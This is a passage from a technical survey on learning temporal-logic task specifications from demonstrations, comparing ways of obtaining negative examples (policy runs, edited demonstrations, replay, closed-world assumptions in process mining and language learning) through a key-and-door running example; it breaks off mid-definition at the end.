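The other experiment started from 300 demonstrations of a robot that went to region A or B, then to region C, and always avoided an obstacle. After four rounds, the formula required the visits to the regions but did not mention the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the visits were enough to separate the demonstrations from the policy's runs, and that their method favours simple formulas. The final policy still completed the task, but the formula would accept a run that hit the obstacle. Runs from a policy that satisfies the current formula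 are useful negatives for a missing rule only if they break that rule.

The labels get less accurate as the policy improves. The share of wrong labels in each new batch equals the policy's success rate, so if the policy succeeds in 90% of its runs, 90% of the new failure labels are wrong. Earlier, less successful runs remain in the data and dilute the error, but each round adds more successes labelled as failures.

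In the key-and-door example, suppose the window is open and the learner starts with GOAL. The policy can satisfy GOAL by climbing straight in, so it produces gnnn, which the program labels a failure. The learner might then move to F(k ∧ F g), which requires the key first. The policy takes the key and climbs through the window, producing kgnn, and the learner moves on to ORDER. The policy then produces kdgk, which satisfies ORDER, and the program labels that a failure too. One formula that still fits is ORDER ∧ F n, which also requires an idle step. The only four-step traces that satisfy it are the four demonstrations, so the policy can do no better than reproduce them, and training stops.

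The learner has passed through GOAL, F(k ∧ F g) and ORDER, and would have done so whichever one the demonstrator intended. It ends with a rule about idling because the stopping condition is that the runs look like demonstrations, not that they succeed. A penalty on long formulas can stop it earlier, since ORDER has size 8 and ORDER ∧ F n has size 11, but then the weight of the penalty determines where it stops.

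Żołna and colleagues measured how much these wrong labels matter for ordinary imitation learning, where the learner is a neural network and there is no formula. They knew which of the agent's runs in their grid world had succeeded, so they removed those runs from the negatives. They gave the agent no other information about success. The smallest sets of demonstrations were 64 times smaller than those an agent needs to learn each task by copying the demonstrated actions. With these sets, removing the wrong labels raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% on one task, from 60.4% to 98.2% on another and from 26.9% to 66.7% on the hardest. With the full sets, the gains were between 1 and 2.5 percentage points. On a task with a single fixed instruction, which is closer to learning one specification, the rate rose from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set. Wrong labels therefore do the most damage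 when demonstrations are few, as they usually are in specification learning. Żołna and colleagues suggest that once the agent succeeds often, the network can tell the agent's runs from the demonstrations only by accidental features, as the learner did with the idle step.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses a version of this game for temporal formulas that limits the harm from mislabelled runs in two ways. A formula must accept every demonstration but is only scored on how many of the policies' runs it rejects, so a successful run with the wrong label lowers the correct formula's score without eliminating it. After the last round, the program compares the policies from all the rounds and returns the formula whose policy chose actions closest to the demonstrator's, which may not be the latest formula. The learner is also given the reward for the task, such as getting close to a goal position,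 and only has to find the constraint that the demonstrator obeyed while earning it.

In one of their tests, which has the same shape as ORDER, an agent had to visit a red region, then a green one, then a blue one. The program learned from 20 demonstrations. In the letters of the running example, with the key for red, the door for green and the goal for blue, the formula it returned is (F g U d) U k. This formula accepts the example's four demonstrations, but it also accepts knnn, because k at the first step satisfies the whole formula. It accepts 98 of the 256 four-step traces, while ORDER accepts 13.

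Cho and colleagues generated 1,000 runs that obeyed the learned formula and found that 18.5% of them broke the true one. Agents may seldom have started inside the red region, so the gap at the first step probably explains only some of these violations. The learned formula is too loose, which is the opposite of the error in the idling rule. The policies in the few rounds of training evidently produced too few runs that satisfied the formula but visited the regions in the wrong order or skipped one.

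## Edited demonstrations labelled as failures

A random run usually goes wrong in several ways at once, so a learner can infer little from it about which step of the task mattered. If a program instead changes only one thing in a successful demonstration, and the new trace really is a failure, that change must be the reason.

Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, built a program on this principle. It learned to describe structures made of toy blocks, such as an arch, from examples that a teacher chose. Some were near misses, which had one flaw that kept them from being arches. When the two uprights touched and the teacher said this was not an arch, the program concluded that the uprights of an arch must not touch. When the top block lay on the ground beside them, it concluded that the uprights must support the top.

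Both conclusions depended on the teacher, who knew the structure was not an arch and had picked a flaw that mattered. Replacing the top brick with a wedge is also a small change, but the teacher presented the result as another arch, so the program widened its description.

A program that edits demonstrations and labels every result a failure can still use Winston's rule. If kdgn succeeds and ndgn fails, and they differ only in the key, then the key matters. But the program labelled ndgn a failure by assumption, so the conclusion only repeats that assumption. Labelling every edit a failure also loses the harmless changes, like the wedge, which would have shown the learner what to ignore.

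### The rule behind each edit

The table shows six kinds of edit to kdgn. Deleting an event here means replacing it with an idle step, so that the trace keeps its length.

| Edit | Result | Rule that the failure label suggests | Really a failure under GOAL? | Really a failure under ORDER? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the key | ndgn | The key is necessary | no | yes |
| Delete the goal | kdnn | Reaching the goal is necessary | yes | yes |
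| Swap key and door | dkgn | The key must come before the door | no | yes |
| Truncate after the door | kd | The agent must finish the task | yes | yes |
| Insert an early visit to the goal | gkdgn | The agent must not reach the goal before taking the key | no | no |
| Repeat the key | kkdgn | The agent may take the key only once | no | no |
| Delay the goal by two steps | kdnngn | The agent must reach the goal by a deadline | no | no |

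The labels on ndgn and dkgn would always lead a learner to choose ORDER over GOAL, whatever the demonstrator wanted. The labels on kdnn and kd are right under both tasks, so they can't help choose between them, though kdnn does rule out F k and F n. The last three labels are wrong under both tasks, so an exact learner that accepted any of them would rule out both GOAL and ORDER.

The third column gives the most natural reading of each label, but a label excludes only one trace, and other rules may exclude it too. A failure label on kdnngn fits "the agent reaches the goal by step four", "the agent reaches the goal within two steps of opening the door", and "the run has at most four steps". In LTLf the last rule is ¬XXXX true, which has size 6 and is smaller than ORDER. It accepts all four demonstrations and rejects the last three traces in the table, so a learner could satisfy those labels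 without learning anything about keys or doors. An editing program can avoid this by keeping the trace length fixed. For example, when it repeats the key, it can drop the idle step, which gives kkdg.

### Editing all four demonstrations

How often an edit produces a false failure depends on the kind of edit and the kind of task. The next table counts every possible edit of each kind across the four demonstrations.

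| Edit | Number of edits | False failures if the task is GOAL | False failures if the task is ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace k, d or g with an idle step | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Swap two neighbouring events | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Cut off the end | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Insert one event anywhere | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The six false failures from swaps under ORDER are copies of other demonstrations. For example, swapping the last two events of kdgn gives kdng. A program can find and remove these copies, and two demonstrations that differ by one swap also show that the order of those two events doesn't matter. But if the demonstrator had shown only kdgn, the program would have labelled kdng a failure.

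Deletions and swaps produce 15 distinct traces once copies and repeats are removed. ORDER rejects all 15, and GOAL rejects three. The failure labels are therefore all correct if the task is ORDER, but 12 are wrong if it is GOAL.

Insertions never produce a real failure here because both tasks require only that certain events happen, in a certain order for ORDER, and adding events to a successful trace can't undo that. The same holds for repetitions and delays, which are special cases of insertion. With a prohibition such as G ¬x, only inserting x can break the rule, while deleting events or cutting a run short never can. A program should therefore delete and swap events if the task is a list of things to achieve, and insert events if it is a list of things to avoid. An engineer may well know which kind of task she has, but a program with only the demonstrations lacks that information. For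 a task of both kinds, it would also need information about which events to insert.

If the task is GOAL, two thirds of the labels on these short traces made by deleting an event are wrong, about the same as the 68% for uniform random four-step traces. Deletions are better than random strings when there are many possible events, because most random strings then contain no key, door or goal. Deleting an event from the demonstrations gives the same twelve traces however many events are possible, and eight of them still separate GOAL from ORDER.

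### Neighbourhoods instead of labels

A learner can also compare a demonstration with its edited copies without calling any of them a failure. In 2005 Smith and Eisner, in *Contrastive Estimation*, proposed this for models of language. Their models give each sequence x a score s(x), a weighted sum of its features, and a higher score makes the sequence more probable. Standard training raises the probability of the observed sentences compared with all possible sentences, which is often too expensive to compute. Contrastive estimation compares each sentence only with a neighbourhood N(x), which contains the sentence itself and altered versions of it, such as those with one word missing or two neighbouring words swapped. For sequences without hidden structure, training maximises

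exp s(x) / Σ exp s(x′), summed over all x′ in N(x),

multiplied over all the observed sentences. If the model also has hidden parts, such as the part of speech of each word, both the numerator and the denominator add up the scores over all their possible values. In his doctoral thesis, Smith (2006) describes the neighbourhood as a set of implicit negative examples.

Suppose a trace scores a weight w if it satisfies a given formula and 0 otherwise. As w grows, the probability of a demonstration within its neighbourhood approaches 1 divided by the number of traces there that satisfy the formula. The table gives these limits for kdgn. Without a formula, the probability is 1/4 in each row.

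| Neighbourhood | Traces in it | With GOAL | With ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | kdgn, ndgn, kngn, kdnn | 1/3 | 1 |
| Swaps | kdgn, dkgn, kgdn, kdng | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Truncations | kdgn, kdg, kd, k | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rows describe the same demonstration. The learner prefers ORDER when the neighbours are deletions or swaps and has no preference when they are truncations, so the result depends on the choice of neighbourhood. The method is still less strict than exact learning. GOAL accepts every trace in the second row, so the weight w has no effect there, whereas an exact learner that treated the three edited traces as failures would discard GOAL permanently. With insertions as neighbours, neither formula would gain or lose anything.

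Smith and Eisner tested the method on tagging words with their parts of speech, using unlabelled text and a dictionary of the tags each word can take. With the same features, it beat expectation maximisation, the standard way to fit a model with hidden parts, and its performance dropped less when they made the dictionary worse. This is good evidence that these neighbourhoods work for language, where removing or moving a word usually damages a sentence. The effect of an edit varies more in tasks, since swapping two steps may ruin a recipe but make no difference to a shopping trip.

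### Replaying the edited run

If a robot or a simulator can carry out the edited run, someone or something can check whether it succeeds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, use this to find the stages of a manipulation task, such as reaching for an object, grasping it and carrying it. They start with a few human demonstrations and proceed as follows:

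1. The program alters a demonstration. It may pick two points on the robot's path and send the arm through a random third point between them, or it may open or close the gripper at a random moment.
2. The robot executes the altered path, and a checker records whether the task succeeded.
3. A language model lists the stages of the task and which stages can directly follow one another.
4. A neural network learns to assign a stage to every state of the robot. In successful runs, each change of stage should be an allowed one, and each failed run should contain at least one forbidden change.

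An edited demonstration can therefore be labelled a success or a failure. If the robot takes a detour but still puts the nut on the peg, the detour becomes a second kind of success, as the wedge did for Winston's program. If the gripper opens on the way and the nut falls, the network learns that the robot must hold the nut while carrying it.

Wang and colleagues tested the network on three simulated tasks, in which the robot lifts a block, places a can in a bin or fits a square nut onto a peg. Its stages matched their hand-defined stages for 83%, 83% and 67% of the states. Without the part of training that uses the success and failure labels, agreement fell to 68%, 67% and 56%. The stages also helped the robot recover from disturbances. On the can task, displacing the arm or opening the gripper reduced success from 93% to 20% for a policy that copied the demonstrations without stages, and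 from 85% to 40% for the policy with stages. On the nut task, the policy with stages succeeded less often than plain copying when undisturbed (25% against 38%) but more often when disturbed (15% against 3%).

They also ran the method on a real robot that had to trace a path through coloured regions in a fixed order. From 20 demonstrations, the robot collected 2,000 labelled runs in two hours without supervision. The program labelled each run by using the corners of every region to check that each change of region was allowed, so the checker already contained the rule. The alterations left the start and end of each path unchanged, so a checker that tested only the robot's final position would have passed every run.

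The same is true in the building with the open window. When the agent replays kdgn without the key, it may well reach the goal. A checker for GOAL labels that run a success, a checker for ORDER labels it a failure, and the learner recovers whichever rule the engineer put into the checker. In the locked building, however, the door stays shut if the agent skips the key, and the run turns into nnnn. Even a checker for GOAL labels this run a failure, so the learner discovers that the key is needed to reach the goal, a fact that nobody programmed in.

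Replay also has practical drawbacks. Wang and colleagues say that their method needs a great many trials and an environment that can return to its starting state. They had no easy way to reset the scene for a task in which the robot scooped marbles from one bowl to another, so people guided the arm through the failures by hand. Outside a simulator, replaying failures can also be dangerous, which is why they were missing from the demonstrations in the first place. For example, confirming a failure label might require driving a car through a red light.

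An edited run can also be labelled a success at a different task. *CAST* (2025) uses such runs to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The method keeps a recorded trajectory up to some point, generates another instruction that the robot could have followed from there, and adds a new ending that carries it out. In the running example, kdnn could become a successful demonstration of "open the door and wait". The method doesn't label the run a failure at the original task, so it can't create a false failure. This works when the learner handles many instructions at once, but it does not show a learner of a single formula which traces to reject.

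### A reference program as the judge

In program verification, a programmer specifies a method, a named piece of a program, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A verifier can prove that the code meets this specification but can't detect when the specification is too weak. Any code satisfies a postcondition that allows every output, just as any trace satisfies the formula "true". The code's actual runs correspond to demonstrations, but there are no examples of wrong outputs.

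*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate near misses as negative examples for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model suggests inputs for a method, running the method on these gives the true outputs, and the model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. One example is a method that returns the largest element of a list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5 and the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A specification that requires only that the result is at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100, which shows that it fails to require the result to come from the list.

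Huang and colleagues use only deterministic methods, which always return the same output for the same input, so any other output is correctly labelled a failure relative to that code. The label therefore doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, as it would if the model were simply asked whether a trace succeeds. The language model is instead used to guess where a specification is likely to be loose, which makes the examples more informative.

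They produced 58,256 wrong outputs for 5,002 programs this way, at a cost of about $250. They then trained four small language models to write specifications by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depended on the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejected, and a model could earn that half only if the specification passed the verifier. On 232 programs from a separate benchmark, specifications from the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs per attempt, up from 18.2% before training. With eight attempts per program, the model produced a verified specification for 16.8% of the programs, up from 11.2%.

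The verifier has to stay in the reward because rewarding a model only for rejecting negatives favours strict specifications, even one that rejects everything. In an ablation, Huang and colleagues removed the points for verification while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of wrong outputs it rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier than before any reinforcement learning. The verifier plays the same role as the rule that a temporal formula must accept every demonstration.

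Negatives can help even when the learner already has a reference specification. For example, one benchmark method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The benchmark's specification requires a matching item to exist if the method answers "yes" but doesn't constrain "no" answers, so it rejects only two of eight wrong answers. A rival training approach rewards a model for writing a specification provably at least as strong as the reference. The model trained this way wrote one that also covers the case where the first item matches, which rejects five, but the reward gave it no incentive to write a stronger one. The model trained on wrong outputs required the answer to be "yes" exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list, which rejects all eight.

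Huang and colleagues note that all of this measures how tightly a specification describes the code, and that it can't recover an intention the code does not contain. If the code has a bug, its wrong output counts as right and the correct output becomes a negative. A correct program can mislead the learner too. Suppose a method returns the position of an item in a list and always picks the first match, although its users would accept any match. The position of the second match then becomes a negative, and the specification wrongly requires the first. A demonstrator who always takes the key, but only out of habit, misleads a learner in the same way.

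Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, alter the program instead of its output. They use HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems with reference solutions. Their tool makes small changes to the operators in a solution, runs the altered program, and keeps an input and its output as a negative only if the output differs from the original solution's. They collected ten negatives per problem, 1,640 in all, and took about 756 positive cases per problem from an existing collection.

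They use these cases to test specifications that language models write for Rocq, a program for writing proofs and checking them by computer. A specification passes if a language model can prove that it accepts every positive case and can't prove that it accepts any negative one. They tested six models, the newest from late 2025. The best wrote passing specifications for 46 of the 164 problems, and the worst for two.

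A proof that a specification accepts a wrong output is conclusive, but a missing proof is not. The test requires no proof when the language model judges that a specification rejects a negative, so a loose specification can pass. The opposite error, in which a correct specification fails, is probably more common. When Yang and colleagues tried the positive cases on 164 expert-written specifications, the best model completed all the proofs for only 50. Many of the low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs.

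### Edits that keep a known formula true

All of the edits so far are meant to produce failures. When part of the specification is known, a program can also make edits that are guaranteed to satisfy that part. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) does this to explain a classifier's predictions. In the paper's example, an estate agency uses a classifier to forecast whether a rental negotiation will succeed. The classifier forecasts failure for one applicant, and the agency wants to see a slightly different negotiation for which it would forecast success.

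Ordinary methods change events freely and can suggest negotiations that could not happen. The agency never does a manual check before the automatic one, which Buliga and colleagues write as (¬manual) U automatic, and it never mixes phone calls, text messages and e-mails in one negotiation. Of five suggested negotiations, one breaks the first rule and two break the second. Buliga and colleagues' program translates such rules into an automaton and searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters candidate traces and keeps the best. The automaton restricts the alterations so that each one preserves the rules.

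If a replacement event moves the automaton to the same state as the original event did, the rest of the run is unchanged and the automaton still accepts it. For the trace kdgn in the running example, the automaton for GOAL allows k, d or n at each of the first two steps, only g at the third and anything at the fourth, which gives 36 traces including the original. The automaton for ORDER allows changes only at the last step, which gives four. The other 32 traces are certain to be successes if the task is GOAL and real failures if it is ORDER, so the program would already have to know the task to be sure of their labels.

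Partial knowledge is more realistic. Somebody who knows the locked building can write down its physical rules. If the program keeps only edits that obey these rules, it never produces ndgn, kngn or dkgn, so it doesn't use negatives to rule out physically impossible traces. Deleting the goal from kdgn still gives kdnn, which is a failure under both tasks. In the building with the open window, those rules no longer hold, so the program can produce ndgn and dkgn again.

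## Treating whatever was never observed as forbidden

A learner can also obtain negatives without generating or editing any trace, by assuming that the demonstrations show everything the task allows. Raymond Reiter named this the closed-world assumption in 1978, in work on databases. Under this assumption, a system treats any fact that does not follow from the database as false. For example, a traveller who finds no flight from Oslo to Quito in an airline's timetable correctly concludes that the airline doesn't offer one, because the timetable lists every flight it operates. A demonstrator, however, usually has no reason to show every way of completing a task.

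### Three strengths of the assumption

How much the assumption excludes depends on what counts as unobserved. The whole-trace rule forbids every trace that is not among the demonstrations. The next-event rule forbids an event after a given history if it never follows that history in the demonstrations. The history can be all earlier events or only the last few. The alphabet rule forbids only events that never occur in the demonstrations.

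The table shows how many mistakes these rules make over all 256 four-step traces when applied to the four demonstrations kdgn, kdng, kndg and nkdg. The next-event rule here uses a history of one event.

| Rule | Traces accepted | Successes rejected if the task is GOAL | Successes rejected if the task is ORDER | Failures accepted if the task is GOAL | Failures accepted if the task is ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
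| Whole-trace | 4 | 171 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-event | 21 | 164 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Alphabet | 256 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 243 |

If the next-event rule uses the complete history, it accepts the same four traces as the whole-trace rule, because an agent that only takes observed steps repeats a demonstration. Shortening the history to one event adds 17 accepted traces, none of which succeeds under ORDER. The rule then ignores everything before the last event, and an idle step came before k, d and g in different demonstrations, so it accepts ngng, in which the agent never touches the key. It still rejects kkdg because no demonstration contains kk.

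The alphabet rule excludes nothing here, since all four events occur. Suppose the building also has a light switch (s) that the demonstrator never touches. The rule then gives G ¬s, which accepts 256 of the 625 four-step traces over five events. Forbidding s would be sensible if it were an emergency stop, but the demonstrator's traces would be the same in either case.

### Negative events at every step

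Process mining is the reconstruction of a business process from the logs of the software that supports it. A log of driving-licence applications records the exams that each applicant took, but not the exams that the office would have refused her. Goedertier, Martens and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events*, point out that algorithms for this task generally assume a complete log without saying so. Their program makes the assumption explicit and adjustable. It adds negative events to the log, each of which records that a particular event could not have happened at a particular point:

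1. The program groups identical traces.
2. At each position of each trace, it considers every event that could have happened instead.
3. It searches the log for a trace with the same preceding events and this alternative in the same position.
4. If it finds none, it records the alternative as a negative event.
5. It keeps only a random share of the negative events, 8% in the experiments, so that they don't swamp the real ones.

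A decision-tree learner then finds the conditions under which each activity happens. The program turns these conditions into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and an activity can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token.

In the paper's example, one applicant takes car classes and another takes motorcycle classes. Both then get insurance and take a theory exam and a practical exam. No applicant in the log took car classes and then the motorcycle practical exam, so the program records that exam as a negative event for the car learner. The tree learner can then discover that the choice of classes determines the practical exam several steps later.

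There are two ways to weaken the assumption. One is to use a window, which limits how far back the histories must match. With a short window, the program finds matches more easily and forbids less, so the log only has to contain every short stretch of the process instead of every complete run. But if the window is too short to include the classes, the program no longer forbids the motorcycle exam and can't learn the connection between them.

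The other device deals with parallel activities, which can happen in any order. Five such activities have 120 possible orders, and going through them twice in a loop allows 14,400, so few logs will contain every order. The program therefore counts reordered versions of recorded traces as observed. It infers from the log which activities are parallel, or an expert tells it. If an engineer says that idle steps are parallel with everything else, the single demonstration kdgn yields all four demonstrations of the running example. If she adds that taking the key and opening the door are parallel, the program accepts eight orders. These include dkgn, which is a failure if the task is ORDER, so her advice has to be correct for the task.

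With the complete history and no reordering, the four demonstrations give 27 distinct negative events, such as g at the start or a second k straight after the first. Each is a claim that no successful run begins that way. For GOAL and ORDER, all 27 claims are false if runs can be longer than four steps, because the agent can still complete the task. A program could instead treat each one as a short finished trace, such as g, kk or kdgk, and label it a failure. Then 8 of the 27 labels are wrong if the task is GOAL and 3 are wrong if it is ORDER, so an exact learner would reject the correct formula in either case. Negative events suit an approval procedure, where each stage determines what may happen next, much better than a task that the agent only has to finish eventually.

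### Testing negative events against known processes

Goedertier and colleagues tested the method on 34 artificial logs. For 33 of them, they also had a reference model, a Petri net assumed to represent the process behind the log. Any artificial negative event that this model allows is a false label, so the share of negative events it allows is the error rate of the closed-world assumption. The rate was zero, to three decimal places, for 22 of the 33 processes and at most 2.3% for another ten. The last process had only six activities but two loops, and 27% of its negative events were false labels. Of the 300 runs in its log, 269 were distinct, so many possible runs had probably not occurred yet.

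To test the program on missing behaviour, Goedertier and colleagues took the 19 logs with at least ten distinct sequences and held out a tenth of the sequences at a time. The program's models allowed 98% of the real events in the held-out runs and forbade 91% of the negative ones. Models from two established programs that add no negative events allowed 97% and 98% of the real events, and both forbade 93% of the negative ones. Making the assumption explicit didn't improve accuracy on average, although the new program could represent some structures that the others missed.

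The test itself relies on the closed-world assumption. It treats events that appear nowhere in the log, including the held-out part, as negative, so a model loses points for allowing a legitimate step that nobody took. Goedertier and colleagues used the whole log because negatives based on the training part alone would have included more false ones. Janssenswillen and Depaire later found important biases when quality measures computed from a log are used to estimate how well a model describes the underlying process.

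In a case study at a European telecom company, staff moved customers' cases between 127 queues, and the software let them send a case to any queue. Every negative event in this log was therefore false as a statement about what the software permitted. A model that allows any sequence describes those permissions correctly, but it scored zero for forbidding negative events. Goedertier and colleagues wanted to describe how staff usually route cases, and the negatives are reasonable for that purpose, but someone who read the result as a specification would mistake staff habits for rules.

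Errors in the log damage closed-world labels less than missing permitted behaviour does. When a faulty run gets into the data, the program treats its steps as observed and forbids less. Swapping random events at the highest noise level, 50%, lowered the share of negative events forbidden by the learned models from 96% to 82%, and the models still allowed 95% of the real events.

### Weighting the guesses

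Log completeness is a matter of degree, but the original program either adds a negative event or leaves it out. vanden Broucke, De Weerdt and colleagues, in *Determining Process Model Precision and Generalization with Weighted Artificial Negative Events*, give each one a weight between 0 and 1. The program looks for every place in the log where the forbidden event did occur and counts how many of the immediately preceding events match, working backwards. The weight is

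1 − (longest match) / (length of the history).

If the event once followed exactly the same history, the weight is 0 and the label has no effect. If the event never directly followed even the last event in that history, the weight is 1.

At the third step of kndg, after kn, the agent could have gone straight to the goal instead. The goal also follows an idle step in kdng, but the event before that is d instead of k. Only one of the two preceding events matches, so going straight to the goal gets a weight of 0.5. The agent could also have idled again, which gets a weight of 1 because no demonstration contains two idle steps in a row. Under ORDER, skipping the door should get the higher weight, because it is a serious mistake and idling twice is harmless.

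Vanden Broucke and colleagues found that, on artificial processes with known models, correct negative events generally had higher weights than incorrect ones. Most candidates got a weight of exactly 0 or 1, usually the right one. When they removed traces from the logs, the weights of incorrect negatives rose, and for some logs their average stayed high when very few traces remained. They also observe that candidates with weights in between are often the most informative, because they reveal choices that depend on earlier ones. A matching trace can lower a weight regardless of how often it occurred, so one recording error can cancel a correct negative.

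They use the weights to score process models on both precision and generalisation. A model that allows a negative event of weight w loses precision in proportion to w and gains generalisation in proportion to 1 − w. On one log with 15 distinct traces, a model that allowed any order scored 0.12 for precision and 1.00 for generalisation. In one version of the calculation, a model that only listed the 15 traces, which a plain closed-world score would have rewarded, scored 1.00 for precision and 0.00 for generalisation.

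Some logs record which activities were available at each step as well as the one chosen, so there is no need to assume that an unobserved activity was forbidden. *Translucent Precision* uses such logs to evaluate models. A robot's log would have to include the actions that the controller would have accepted, although an available action can still lead to failure.

Independent labels provide another check. The 2019 Process Discovery Contest had labelled test traces, and *DisCoveR* (2020) classified 96.1% of them correctly, coming second. Such labels are still unusual in this field, and *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) notes that the vast majority of methods learn from a single class of recorded traces.

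### Complete outputs and random examples

Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge, has a narrower version of this assumption, called output completeness. When each example pairs an input with an output, the learner assumes that the data include every correct output for each input that appears in them. Raymond Mooney and Mary Elaine Califf used output completeness in the 1990s to learn English past tenses. If the data give "slept" for "sleep", the learner can reject a rule that produces "sleeped" without being given that form as a negative example. It assumes nothing about verbs that are missing from the data. However, "dream" has two past tenses, so if the data contain only "dreamed", the learner wrongly treats "dreamt" as an error.

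Huang and colleagues' wrong outputs for Dafny programs rely on the same assumption, which they made safe by using only methods with a single output per input. For traces, one can treat the history as the input and the next event as the output. Output completeness is then the next-event rule with the complete history, and it has the same problem as with dreamed and dreamt, because the demonstrator may have had several good next steps and shown only one.

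Stephen Muggleton's 1996 work on learning from positive data does without labels for unseen cases. As Goedertier and colleagues summarise it, he showed in a Bayesian framework that a learner can acquire logic programs with arbitrarily low error from positive examples alone, by trading the size of a hypothesis against its generality. Applied to traces, the reasoning runs as follows. Suppose the demonstrator chooses at random among the four-step traces that the task accepts. If a formula accepts a share q of all such traces, the probability of a particular set of m demonstrations is proportional to (1/q)^m, so each new demonstration favours narrower formulas, an effect known as the size principle. Larger formulas start with a lower prior probability. If each additional subformula divides this probability by e (about 2.7), then the learner should choose the formula with the highest value of

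m · ln(1/q) − size.

| Formula | Size | Share of traces accepted | Score after 2 demonstrations | Score after 3 | Score after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 2 | 68% | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| ORDER | 8 | 5% | −2.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| ORDER ∧ F n | 11 | 1.6% | −2.7 | 1.5 | 5.6 |

Of these three formulas, GOAL leads after two demonstrations and the formula that requires an idle step leads from the third onwards. ORDER never leads. Only 4 of the 13 traces that satisfy ORDER contain an idle step, so a demonstrator choosing at random would include one four times in a row with a probability of about 0.9%. But the idle steps may appear only because the recorder ran for four steps and the task took three. The conclusion that an idle step is required therefore depends on the assumption about how the demonstrator chose.

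### The same argument about children and grammar

Linguists have debated this inference for decades. Children hear mostly grammatical sentences, and adults seldom correct children's grammar, yet children learn which sentences to avoid. In 1981 Noam Chomsky suggested that they might use indirect negative evidence. If a construction does not appear in simple sentences where a child would expect it, she can conclude that the language excludes it. This is a closed-world inference limited to constructions the child had reason to expect.

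Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl applied the idea in 2004 to the English word "one". When somebody points out a red bottle and then "another one", the word could stand for "bottle" or for "red bottle". A second red bottle fits both readings, but Regier and Gahl argued that a child can learn which is right without hearing a sentence that rules the other out. If "one" just meant "bottle", speakers would sometimes use it for a green bottle after mentioning a red one. The longer the child goes without hearing this, the less likely the broader reading becomes.

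There are two good objections. First, the learner must already be considering both readings, and those who believe that grammar is partly innate can say that this is the knowledge they meant. Second, speakers never utter most grammatical sentences, so the child learns almost nothing from the absence of a particular sentence. Indirect negative evidence works best for general patterns that should come up often, and the same is true of demonstrations.

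### How many demonstrations make absence informative

Suppose a permitted step appears in a share r of demonstrations, and the demonstrations are independent. The probability that it is still unseen after m of them is

(1 − r)^m.

For r = 5% and m = 20 demonstrations, this probability is 0.36, so a closed-world learner would forbid such a step more than a third of the time.

| Share of demonstrations with the step | Unseen after 4 | Unseen after 20 | Unseen after 100 | Demonstrations needed to get below 5% |
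|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.0001% | almost 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 41% | 1.2% | almost 0 | 14 |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 37% | 299 |

These figures are for a single step, but a task may permit many rare ones. If 30 permitted steps each appear in 5% of demonstrations, a learner with 20 demonstrations will forbid about 11 of them on average. More demonstrations make these false failures rarer, whereas drawing more random negatives made them more likely.

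The calculation also shows why the three rules need different amounts of data. If a demonstrator intends GOAL and picks uniformly at random among its 175 four-step successes, any particular success has an 89% chance of being unseen after 20 demonstrations, so the whole-trace rule rejects most successes. The pair dk, a key taken straight after opening the door, occurs in 12% of the successes and has an 8% chance of being unseen. The event d occurs in 63% of them, so the learner will almost certainly have seen it.

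A relation that holds in more than a hundred traces may still not be required. *Log Skeletons* (2018) describes a program that learns relations such as "this activity always comes before that one" from a log and rejects traces that violate them. It classified 194 of 200 test traces correctly. One of its errors was to reject a valid trace in which activity w came before activity r, because r came first in all 113 relevant traces. The paper describes 113 traces as sufficient to conclude that r must come first. But if the opposite order occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in 113 is 32%. That chance is below 5% only if the opposite order occurs in at least 2.6% of runs.

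A step's absence from the demonstrations is evidence that it is forbidden when the step would probably have appeared if the task allowed it. If a permitted step appears in a share r of demonstrations and a forbidden step never appears, then observing m demonstrations without the step multiplies the odds that it is forbidden by 1/(1 − r)^m. For r = 5% and m = 20, the factor is 2.8, so initial odds of one to ten rise to 0.28 to one, which is a probability of 22%. That is some evidence, but far too little for the permanent ban that an exact learner would impose.

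A habit can reduce r to zero for steps that the task allows, and the factor then stays at 1 after any number of demonstrations. A thousand demonstrations of the same routine therefore provide no evidence about whether the window is forbidden. The evidence is stronger if the unused option would have served the demonstrator's purpose better, because she then had a reason to take it. Several demonstrators with different habits also help, because a step that one never takes may be routine for another.

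A fixed workspace has a similar effect, which can be easy to overlook when there are many recordings. Suppose the window is open in half of all buildings, and demonstrators climb through it in 10% of runs when it is open, so 5% of all runs use it. With 20 demonstrations in 20 different buildings, the probability that the learner never sees the window used is 0.36, as before. If all 20 take place in one building, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or 0.56, because the window may have been shut the whole time. With 200 demonstrations in that building it is still 0.50, so 20 recordings in different buildings are better evidence about the window than 200 in the same one.

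## Learning from one class with the tightest formula that fits

A closed-world rule forbids anything absent from the demonstrations, even if the resulting description of the task is awkward. Other methods search short formulas or small automata for one that accepts every demonstration and forbids as much else as possible. Researchers call this one-class learning because all the examples are successes.

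The learner receives a set P of demonstrations and a size bound b. (Most papers call the bound n, which here stands for the idle event.) It must return a formula that

- accepts every trace in P,
- has size at most b, and
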